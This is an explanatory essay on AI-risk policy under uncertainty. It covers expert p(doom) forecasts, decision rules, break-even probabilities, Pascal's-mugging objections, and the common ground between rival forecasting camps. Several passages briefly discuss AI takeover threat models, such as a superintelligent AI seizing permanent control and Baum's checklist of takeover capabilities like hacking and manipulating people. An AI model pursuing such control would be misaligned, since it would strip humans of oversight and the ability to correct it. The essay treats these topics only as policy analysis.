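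Bias can also make estimates too low. AI companies' employees and investors have a financial interest in the technology being safe, and academics may not want to sound like cranks. Humanity's survival so far can also make extinction seem unlikely, but anyone alive to make a forecast would see that same record, however dangerous the past had been. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in another footnote that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for this less persuasive. They set them aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to defend their estimates. That may be a fair way to allocate the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

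### What a government owes its citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on publishing model weights, for example, would hurt many people and companies that benefit from open models. Unlike a bettor offered unexplained odds, they couldn't refuse, so the government would owe them an explanation. The median forecaster's answer of 3% wouldn't be much of one.

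This is a good argument against restricting people on the basis of a survey. It is a weaker argument for leaving AI companies alone, because someone who thinks AI may kill her can also reasonably reject a company's decision to build it. The risk is imposed on her, as a law is on the company, and she can't opt out.

A government can also justify AI policy without relying on anyone's p(doom). Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies are under pressure to outdo each other whatever the consequences for society, and are unlikely to pay for the harm their systems do to everyone else. Citizens can check both claims, and governments have long used the same reasoning to justify rules on pollution. These claims support some regulation of AI, but they probably can't support a worldwide halt without further evidence about how bad the harm might be.

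### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay recommends policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. They still see a use for forecasts of measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs, if the question is sensible. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

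They made a fuller proposal in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It draws on the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who describe four approaches to new technology. Risk analysis and precaution require regulators to identify dangers before anyone uses the technology, which is hard with AI. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, but the cause may be difficult to prove, and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work. Resilience means preparing now so that society can absorb harm and keep working, even if nobody knows exactly what the harm will be.

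Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor list would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Governments could hire more technical experts, build early warning systems, protect the free press and give legal protection to researchers who look for flaws in AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on how criminals and terrorists actually use AI, since they think strikingly little is known about it. They hope people with very different expectations of AI can support all of these measures.

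In May 2026 they defended the approach against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures, but the more of these features a measure has, the better the justification they demand.

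Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions on access to powerful AI would last. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the techniques for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that models anyone can download are at most months behind the best. If restrictions delay access by only months, they argue, the urgent task is to prepare for everyone having the technology.

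Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, software companies improved their products, tested them automatically and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free for years, and they have been used mainly for defense. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend closer checks on who orders what from synthetic biology companies, which would also help against attackers who had never used AI.

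All of these are defences against people who misuse AI. If an AI permanently took control, nobody could recover and fix the flaw. Better computer security would make a takeover harder, but the fact that defences eventually kept up with worms doesn't mean they will keep up with a superintelligent attacker. That inference would use worms as a reference class for an unprecedented event, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasters for choosing reference classes for such events.

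Slow-moving government is also a problem for resilience, which needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. A fair comparison would assume that the same government runs both the resilience programme and the restrictions.

### Is it possible to avoid a probability?

Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She points out that they make estimates of their own. They say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. She also asks what range of estimates they want policies to be compatible with.

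Narayanan and Kapoor have even come close to giving a number. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimistic. This suggests they would use the label for someone at around 0.015%.

A decision not to act also relies on a probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose a homeowner who cares only about average costs turns down a $500 policy that would fully cover the loss of a $500,000 house. He is acting as if the chance of losing the house that year is below one in a thousand. If the real chance is one in a hundred, he has made a mistake. *Radical Optionality* makes the same point about AI policy, where delay has risks of its own even though deep uncertainty makes it tempting.

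Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they oppose restrictions because restrictions would probably backfire, whatever the size of the risk. But that claim also needs evidence. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can say how large the risk is, it is odd to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

The same difficulty affects their cautious, provisional support for open models despite the risk of releasing a dangerous system. That support is sensible only if such a system is unlikely to appear before governments can change course. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to their treating "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category. Such a risk may turn out to be zero or large, and calling it speculative doesn't establish which is more likely.

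However, one can agree with their policies without agreeing with their forecast. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual first effects don't mean AI must be like earlier technologies. But it concedes that their policy conclusions may be correct, since slowing defensive technology would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends putting numbers on unique events. He compares a fair coin with one that you suspect is biased, though you don't know toward which side. The probability of heads is 50% for both, although you know much more about the fair coin. A probability describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, given what you know, and how much you know is a separate question. Making experts say "unlikely" instead of "5%" wouldn't change their opinions, but we would understand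 them less well.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this, but they object that the AI estimates have too little basis. One of Alexander's own examples illustrates the problem. He says that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI can destroy the world should answer 50%. But if that person considered three outcomes, such as catastrophe, transformation and neither, the same reasoning would give each a probability of one third. When people know very little, their estimates can depend on how they divide up the possibilities.

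Hickman expects numbers to become more useful as people revise them. In December 2021, while commentators still disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34%. Their forecast was 45% in late January and reached 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. But they could follow events directly relevant to the question, and they soon learned the outcome. Estimates of AI risk have been much harder to shift with evidence, as the Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes showed.

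Writing down probabilities also makes it possible to find mistakes. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible but that an attack would be worrying.

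Governments already act on risks that nobody can measure well. Hickman cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 US presidential election from the results of elections before 1804. Governments still spend heavily on deterrence and arms control. This doesn't prove that acting on contested risks is wise. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

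So governments can't avoid probabilities altogether. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can currently show whether 1% or 10% is closer to the truth, and that a government needs better reasons than a survey result before it restricts anyone. Governments would benefit from a way of choosing policies that doesn't depend on the exact figure.

### Rules for choosing without trusted probabilities

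Economists and philosophers have devised several such rules, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a government can let AI companies go fast, make them adopt safeguards, or stop them. In the "danger" column, AI causes a catastrophe if nobody takes precautions. The numbers measure how much better or worse each result is than stopping, in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Safe transformation | Danger | Ordinary technology | Worst result | Largest regret |
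|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −1,000 | 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Safeguard | 80 | −50 | 8 | −50 | 50 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst loss is 1,000 from going fast, 50 from using safeguards and zero from stopping, so a government that follows maximin stops. Most people would find that too timid, because the government would still stop if a safe transformation were worth a million, or if safeguards reduced the worst loss from 50 to 1.

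Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. A policy's regret in a given outcome is how much worse it does than the best policy for that outcome. If AI is safe, stopping has a regret of 100, because going fast would have yielded 100. If AI is dangerous, safeguards have a regret of 50, because stopping would have avoided the loss. The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which here is safeguards.

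Neither rule needs probabilities, but minimax regret depends heavily on the payoffs. If the benefits of a safe transformation were half as large, stopping would have a maximum regret of 50, the same as safeguards. If they were smaller still, the government should stop under this rule. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure the benefits lost to restrictions, and if they are right, the rule is of limited use.

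Someone also has to decide which outcomes get a column in the table. Suppose we add one in which a hostile country builds the technology first if the government stops its own companies, and we score that result −200. The worst result of stopping is now −200, so maximin favours safeguards as long as they score better than that in the new column. Whether the column belongs in the table depends on whether the outcome is likely enough to take seriously, so using maximin still requires a judgement about probability.

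Precaution is a looser idea, with weak and strong forms. In the weak form, which governments adopted for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty about serious or irreversible damage is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures. The safeguards in the table fit this form well. In the strong form, nobody may go ahead with an activity until they have shown that it is safe, so the government would stop AI until then. But stopping can be dangerous too, for instance if it delays a cure or leaves hospitals without defences against hackers, so the strong form, applied consistently, can forbid every option, including doing nothing.

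### How much the probability matters

It is useful to see what a government would do if it did trust the probabilities. Suppose a safe transformation has a fixed 30% chance, danger has a probability p, and AI otherwise turns out to be ordinary. The expected values are then:

Fast: 0.3 × 100 − 1,000p + 10 × (0.7 − p) = 37 − 1,010p

Safeguard: 0.3 × 80 − 50p + 8 × (0.7 − p) = 29.6 − 58p

Stop: 0

In this example, going fast is best when the risk is below about 0.8%, safeguards are best from there up to about 51%, and above that the government should stop. A minister who puts the risk at 3% and one who puts it at 30% would therefore both vote for safeguards.

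This only works because the safeguards are so effective. They give up a fifth of the benefits and remove 95% of the harm. Suppose they removed only a fifth of the harm, so that danger cost 800 instead of 50. Each payoff from safeguards would then be exactly four-fifths of the payoff from going fast, so safeguards could never be the best choice. The middle range vanishes at about 3.7%, below which the government should go fast and above which it should stop. Here are the expected values for a few probabilities:

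| Probability of danger | Fast | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 33.2 | 29.4 | 26.5 | 0 |
| 3% | 6.7 | 27.9 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 10% | −64 | 23.8 | −51.2 | 0 |
| 60% | −569 | −5.2 | −455.2 | 0 |

The first three probabilities match the superforecasters' estimate, the AI experts' estimate from the same tournament and the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, although those estimates don't measure quite the same thing as p. With strong safeguards available, wrongly trusting the superforecasters would do much more harm than wrongly ignoring them. If they are right, requiring safeguards is 3.8 worse than going fast, but if the danger is really 10%, going fast is 87.8 worse than requiring safeguards. With weak safeguards, the best policy changes from going at full speed when the danger is 3% to stopping altogether when it is 10%.

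Robust decision making is a method for finding weaknesses of this kind. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it for long-term problems such as water supply, where nobody can agree on a forecast. They test a proposed policy under many assumptions, look for the combinations that make it fail badly, then change the policy and test it again. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well under most plausible assumptions, even if it is the best under few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong.

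In the example, this method shows how effective the safeguards have to be. If the danger is 10%, they have to remove at least 71% of the harm to be better than stopping. If it is 3%, they have to remove only about a quarter to be better than going fast. A government deciding whether to rely on safeguards might therefore learn more by testing them than by commissioning another survey of p(doom).

A commenter on *Probabilities prioritization and Bayesian mindset* prefers robust decision making to arguments over exact probabilities. The commenter imagines an analyst who insists that the risk is 27.45% and an impatient decision-maker who only wants to know what else would halve it. The decision-maker's question is often the better one, but the value of halving a risk still depends on its size. Halving a 20% risk removes 10 percentage points, while halving a 0.02% risk removes 0.01 percentage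 points.

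## When is a probability large enough to act on?

An alien invasion next year has a non-zero probability, and governments are right not to prepare for it. So when the risk from AI is called "non-zero and possibly significant", the "non-zero" part isn't enough to make AI urgent. "Possibly significant" might be, if it means that you give some real weight to a view on which the risk is large. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the alarmed researchers are right, and they put the risk at 20%. Your estimate must then be at least 10% × 20% = 2%, even if you are sure there is no risk if they are wrong. The alien case is different because hardly anyone gives a 10% chance to a theory on which aliens are likely to invade.

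People sometimes say "possibly significant" when they mean only that the probability is non-zero. You can find out whether they mean more than that by asking how likely they think the worrying view is to be correct, and how large the risk is if it is.

### Averaging over rival theories

Suppose you can't decide between three theories of AI. You have 60% credence in a theory that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01%, 30% in one that puts it at 1%, and 10% in one that puts it at 20%. Your overall estimate is

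0.6 × 0.01% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.006% + 0.3% + 2% ≈ 2.3%.

Nearly nine-tenths of this total comes from the theory you find least likely. If you replaced the 0.01% from the theory you find most likely with zero, the total would still be about 2.3%.

The averaging works like a random draw from ten boxes of 10,000 lottery tickets each. Six boxes contain one losing ticket each, three contain 100 each and one contains 2,000. If you pick a box at random and draw a ticket, your chance of losing is about 2.3%, because 2,306 of the 100,000 tickets lose. That is the overall chance even though the chance in most of the boxes is only 0.01%.

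The same reasoning applies to a single argument that might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss reports that put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Such a report gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

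Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The real chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, though most were rounding or copying errors.

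A sceptic about AI faces the same problem. If her argument puts the risk at one in a million, but she allows a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 2% if it were, her overall estimate should be about 0.1%. A second, independent argument that was equally reliable would lower it to about 0.005%, because the 2% risk would apply only if both arguments were flawed.

Doubt about theories can lower an estimate as well as raise it. If Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, allowed a 10% chance that his reasoning is flawed and a 5% risk in that case, his estimate would fall to about 90%. Doubt matters most for people whose arguments imply near certainty. It also doesn't determine how much weight the worrying theory deserves. In the three-theory example, moving most of the worst theory's weight to the best one, leaving the worst with 2%, would cut the overall risk from 2.3%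 to 0.7%.

### Combining different people's estimates

Now suppose the same figures come from ten experts. Six say 0.01%, three say 1% and one says 20%. A government could average them and get 2.3% again, but many forecasters would use a geometric pool instead. They convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), raise the odds to the power of their weight, multiply the results and convert back:

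(0.0001/0.9999)^0.6 × (0.01/0.99)^0.3 × (0.2/0.8)^0.1 ≈ 0.0009.

This gives a probability of about 0.09%, roughly a twenty-sixth of the average.

People who favour geometric pooling point out that averaging can give too little weight to what the best-informed person knows. Suppose an outsider puts a risk at 20%, and an insider lowers her own estimate from 1% to 0.01% after seeing new evidence. The average only falls from 10.5% to 10%, while the geometric pool falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. Geometric pooling has also been slightly more accurate than averaging on several hundred Metaculus questions whose answers are now known, but those results don't show which method works better for estimating the risk of extinction.

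*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the average instead, using the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The average is 5.5% and the geometric pool is 3.2%. If she thinks one expert is right and the other is wrong, she is in the same position as someone drawing from the boxes, so she should use the average. Geometric pooling also gives a near-veto to anyone who is wildly overconfident. If one expert says 20% and another says one in a trillion, the geometric pool is about one in two million.

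The best way to combine the experts' forecasts therefore depends on why they disagree. The geometric pool is a reasonable choice if each expert has different evidence, but the average is better if they believe different theories and at most one can be right. Disagreement about AI looks more like the second case, because months of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did little to change people's minds. But an average depends heavily on which experts are included. If one more of the ten experts said 20% instead of 0.01%, the average would rise from 2.3% to 4.3%.

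Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests breaking the question into parts before averaging. He asks for the probability of four claims, assuming no relevant change in regulation: (A) within ten years we will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford, (B) someone will then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal, (C) someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and (D) existing defences will protect us. The risk is roughly

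P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Bengio wants to calculate this product for each set of answers and then average the products. The order affects the result. Suppose one expert answers 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%, which implies a 9% risk, and another answers 10%, 2%, 2% and 95%, which implies about 0.02%. The average risk is 4.5%. Averaging their answers to each question first would give only 1.7%, because it would ignore that the same expert is pessimistic about every step.

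### The break-even probability

Whether 2.3% is enough to act on depends on what acting costs. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a measure removes, and C the cost of the measure. The measure lowers the probability by r × p, so on average it prevents a loss of r × p × L. It is worth its cost if that is more than C, or in other words if

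p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which falls as the possible loss grows. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, and the paper argues that rough, contested probabilities are normal in cost-benefit analysis.

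For a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States, the loss is 340 million people × $10 million, or $3.4 quadrillion. A measure that costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk then breaks even at 1/(0.1 × 3,400), which is about 0.3%. Other costs and effects give very different thresholds:

| Cost of the measure | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
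| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0006% |
| $1 trillion | 2.9% | 0.29% | 0.06% |
| $10 trillion | 29% | 2.9% | 0.59% |

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would just about justify the $1 trillion measure that removes a tenth of the risk. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, from the later study, would justify the measure only if it removed about a quarter of the risk.

If a halt cost $10 trillion and removed half the risk, anyone who puts the risk above 0.6% should support it (bottom right-hand corner). But a halt could cost far more than that once we count the cures and economic growth it delays, and the threshold would then be higher.

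The value of a statistical life is also a poor guide to risks this large. At the 0.3% threshold, each American pays about $2,900 to cut their own risk of death by one in 3,400. Regulators base their figure of $10 million a life on much smaller risks. Someone with $50,000 in savings might pay $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death, but can't pay $1 million to avoid a one in ten chance. Valuing every American's life at $10 million gives a total of $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year. If $3 million a life were more realistic for a risk of this size, the threshold would be about 1%.

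Other omissions make the threshold too high. The calculation leaves out everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born. It also omits a permanent loss of human control that kills nobody, although that counts as a catastrophe.

The share of the risk that a measure would remove is as much of a guess as the risk itself, and a tenfold mistake about either has the same effect. A measure could even increase the risk. Suppose it has a 60% chance of removing a quarter of the risk and a 40% chance of adding an eighth to it. On average it removes 15% − 5% = 10% of the risk. If it might add two-fifths instead of an eighth, it would on average increase the risk by 1%, and no probability of catastrophe would be large enough to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of objection to restrictions on AI.

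### Is this Pascal's wager?

Blaise Pascal argued that we should live as though God exists, because even a small chance of infinite happiness is worth any earthly sacrifice. If the loss L is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, so any "non-zero" probability would be enough to justify acting. Critics of AI safety say its supporters reason the same way. Bengio replies that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite and that a probability of 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of researchers, is nothing like Pascal's case. The calculation above supports him, since it uses a finite loss and can show that acting isn't justified.

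A finite loss can still cause trouble for expected-value reasoning if it is large enough. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* summarises Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomically high reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but he maximises expected value, and the promised reward is large enough to outweigh his doubts. Balfour's own mugger appeals to research on existential risk and the vast future humanity might have, so he doesn't need magic.

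Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the attitude that leads Pascal to hand over his money. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any sure gain and any tiny probability, some prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure gain. In the paper's main example, you can spend $2,000 on bed nets and certainly save one life, or give it to research that will almost certainly achieve nothing but might allow infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

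Wilkinson finds this as counterintuitive as anyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse. In one of his arguments, most people would give up saving one life for certain to get a 99% chance of saving ten, and would then accept a slightly smaller chance of saving a hundred. If each step multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the lives by ten, the chance of saving anyone after 2,000 steps is about two in a billion. Every step looked like an improvement, so it seems that this last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

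*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, presents a trilemma. You can accept the last gamble, which they call reckless. You can be timid and refuse one of the steps, turning down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or you can deny that a chain of improvements has to end in something better than its start. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, rejects fanaticism and says his conviction has grown stronger on reflection. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, thinks reasonable people may take a range of attitudes between the extremes.

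Others, including the philosopher Bradley Monton, propose that we ignore probabilities that are small enough. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, drew the line at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The main estimates of AI risk exceed even this rather high threshold. The sceptics' 0.12% is 12 times as high, and the researchers' latest median of 10% is a thousand times as high. Someone who dismisses 1% as Pascalian may just be bad at thinking about small risks, as many people are. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

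The relevant probability is the probability that your action changes the outcome, rather than the size of the risk. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and that a stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging, because handing over your wallet almost certainly makes no difference.

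A government's chance of preventing a catastrophe can still be fairly large. If the risk is 3% and a law removes a tenth of it, the law has a 0.3% chance of preventing the catastrophe, well above Buffon's threshold. A single person's chance is much smaller. If 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by about one in a million. Thornley thinks individuals still have a good enough chance, because most of his readers are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. That seems optimistic, since people with such connections may not be able to change a leader's mind, and the same contacts can also pass on bad advice.

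A reply to Thornley's post gives a better answer by pointing out that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. If all 10,000 people followed Buffon's rule, they would all stay at home, and the risk would be one percentage point higher. Anyone who ignores small probabilities has to apply the rule to what the whole group can achieve, not to what each member can.

The charge of fanaticism does apply to some arguments for AI safety. Suppose someone thinks the risk is one in a billion. By the break-even formula, removing a tenth of it is worth $340,000 to Americans alive today. To justify spending $1 trillion on that reduction, he would have to count about three million times as many lives, most of them in a distant future that may never happen. He would be in the same position as Balfour's victim. But someone who puts the risk at 3% can justify the same spending by counting only Americans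 alive today.

### Does extinction call for special attention?

Bengio argues that some risks, such as human extinction, would be so catastrophic that they need "special attention", if only to make sure their probability is infinitesimal. He thinks anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence.

This is a good argument if special attention means research. A $1 billion programme that removed 1% of the risk would break even at a probability of about 0.003%, which is lower than almost any estimate in the dispute. Baum (2024) goes further in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, arguing that an extreme risk can be worth analysing even when experts agree it is minimal, because the experts may be wrong.

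But nobody could show that the probability is infinitesimal. The reasoning of Ord and colleagues implies that an argument that AI is safe can't bring the estimated risk much below the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is. A government that required such proof would face the same problem as the strong form of precaution, because slowing AI down could raise another extinction risk, such as that of an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have helped to stop.

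Bengio compares surveys of AI researchers to economists' long-term forecasts and says the surveys are an important signal but not enough to drive policy by themselves. If the researchers' 5% estimate were seventeen times too high, the $1 trillion measure that removes a tenth of the risk would still break even. A more expensive or less effective measure would break even only if the overestimate were much smaller.

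Baum accepts different standards for studying a risk and acting on it. He compared the language models of the time with seven characteristics that an AI might need to take over the world, such as hacking, strategic planning and the ability to manipulate people, and concluded that they fell well short. He recommended watching for changes and said that aggressive measures might not be warranted unless warning signs appeared. His assessment of the models is now two years old, but the rule of looking for warning signs before taking aggressive measures doesn't depend on it.

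A warning sign could change whether a measure is worth its cost. A $10 trillion measure that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at an overall risk of 2.9%, so it isn't worth its cost at 2.3%. If a warning sign raised your credence in the worst of the three theories from 10% to 30%, your estimate of the overall risk would rise to about 6%, and the measure would be worth it.

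## Why can people with different forecasts agree that the matter is urgent?

Two people can support the same measure even if one puts the risk of an AI catastrophe fifty times higher than the other. Both only need to put the risk above the measure's break-even probability, which depends on what the measure costs and how much of the risk it removes. So people with very different forecasts can agree on cheap, effective measures while disagreeing about expensive ones.

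### Cheap and expensive measures

Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion research programme that removes 1% of the risk, a $1 trillion set of safeguards that removes 10%, and a long halt that removes 20% but costs $30 trillion in forgone benefits. If losing everyone in the United States again counts as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, the three policies break even when the probability of that loss is about 0.03%, 0.3% and 4.4%, respectively.

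Three hypothetical advisers put the risk at 0.38%, 3% and 20%. The first two figures are the median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, and the third is the median estimate of the worried experts in its later study. The table shows how much the reduction in risk should be worth to each adviser.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even | Worth at 0.38% | Worth at 3% | Worth at 20% |
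|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $10 billion | 0.03% | $129 billion | $1 trillion | $6.8 trillion |
| Safeguards | $1 trillion | 0.3% | $1.3 trillion | $10 trillion | $68 trillion |
| Halt | $30 trillion | 4.4% | $2.6 trillion | $20 trillion | $136 trillion |

All three advisers should support the research and the safeguards, but only the third should support the halt. The first two give the same advice on every measure, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of eight. Two advisers who put the risk at 4% and 5% would disagree about the halt, despite their similar forecasts.

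The agreement on research is much more secure than the agreement on safeguards. The first adviser's forecast of 0.38% is 13 times the break-even probability for the research, but only 1.3 times that for the safeguards. If the safeguards removed 5% of the risk instead of 10%, their break-even probability would be about 0.6%, and he should oppose them.

People with the same forecast can also disagree. Suppose a fourth adviser also puts the risk at 20%, but expects other countries to carry on during a halt, so the halt would remove only 2% of the risk. By her estimate, a halt would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 44%, so she should oppose it.

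Many measures have benefits that have nothing to do with catastrophe, and these lower the threshold. If B is the value of the other benefits, a measure is worth its cost when

p > (C − B) / (r × L).

A $10 billion programme to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe would be worth its cost even to someone who put that risk at zero, if it also prevented $12 billion of ordinary computer crime. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) cites Baum's suggestion that measures to help society withstand catastrophes often have near-term benefits of this kind.

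### Expecting AI late but preparing now

This explains why people agree that a measure is worth taking, but not why they would want to take it soon. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may still have reason to act soon, because 2050 is usually a median, which leaves a lot of probability for earlier dates. Suppose she gives a 15% chance that AGI arrives by 2036, and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives by then. The risk from early arrival alone is then 1.5%, five times the break-even probability for the safeguards. She should want them in place by 2036, provided they work as well against early AGI as against late AGI.

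People may also doubt their own forecasts. At a meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants' estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely. Several pointed out that experts' forecasts had moved earlier over time, which strengthened the case for planning early.

Preparation can take a long time. Stix and Maas give the example of scientists who organised in the 1950s and 1960s to oppose defences against ballistic missiles. They agreed on concrete goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. An AI treaty might need equipment as well as diplomacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wants chips with tamper-resistant devices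 that show what the chips are being used for. The devices still need development, so inspectors would have to visit data centres in person at first.

Some options may also disappear. MIRI's plan depends on training the most advanced AI requiring thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. If more companies learn to make the chips, or better algorithms let smaller clusters do the same work, inspectors may no longer be able to find everyone who can train such AI. Someone who sees no need for a halt today could still want governments to start tracking chips while it is feasible.

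Claims that time to act is running out deserve some suspicion, because campaigners for many causes make them. Stix and Maas made one in January 2021, when they warned that AI policy would become more rigid as interest groups formed and the public settled on a view of the technology. More than five years later, American states were still passing new kinds of AI law. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three of these laws call them the strongest "so far". But Stix and Maas's other worry, that people were starting to see AI as an arms race, has held up better.

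### What two opposing camps agreed on

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and build AI far beyond human ability within about three years. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. Many readers treated the two as opposite ends of the debate.

That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini was there too. Over two days they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted an essay about what they had in common, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. It appeared in November as Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues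 (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Their agreement centers on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Until someone builds it, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology. They think people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to other tasks, and industries will hand work over to AI slowly, as they come to trust it. Both sides agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

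The two sides agree fairly well about what would happen with strong AGI and what would happen without it, but they disagree about how likely it is to arrive soon. *AI 2027* gives it a better-than-even chance of arriving within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon. A government doesn't have to resolve this disagreement before it adopts measures that would be useful either way.

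Kapoor and colleagues list several such measures. They want developers to disclose their safety precautions, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI systems. No current AI should have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Since nobody has solved alignment, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

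Both sides also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it against hackers. Both would consider it dangerous for a company to improve its AI rapidly in secret, and they want information about new capabilities and safety incidents to reach the public quickly.

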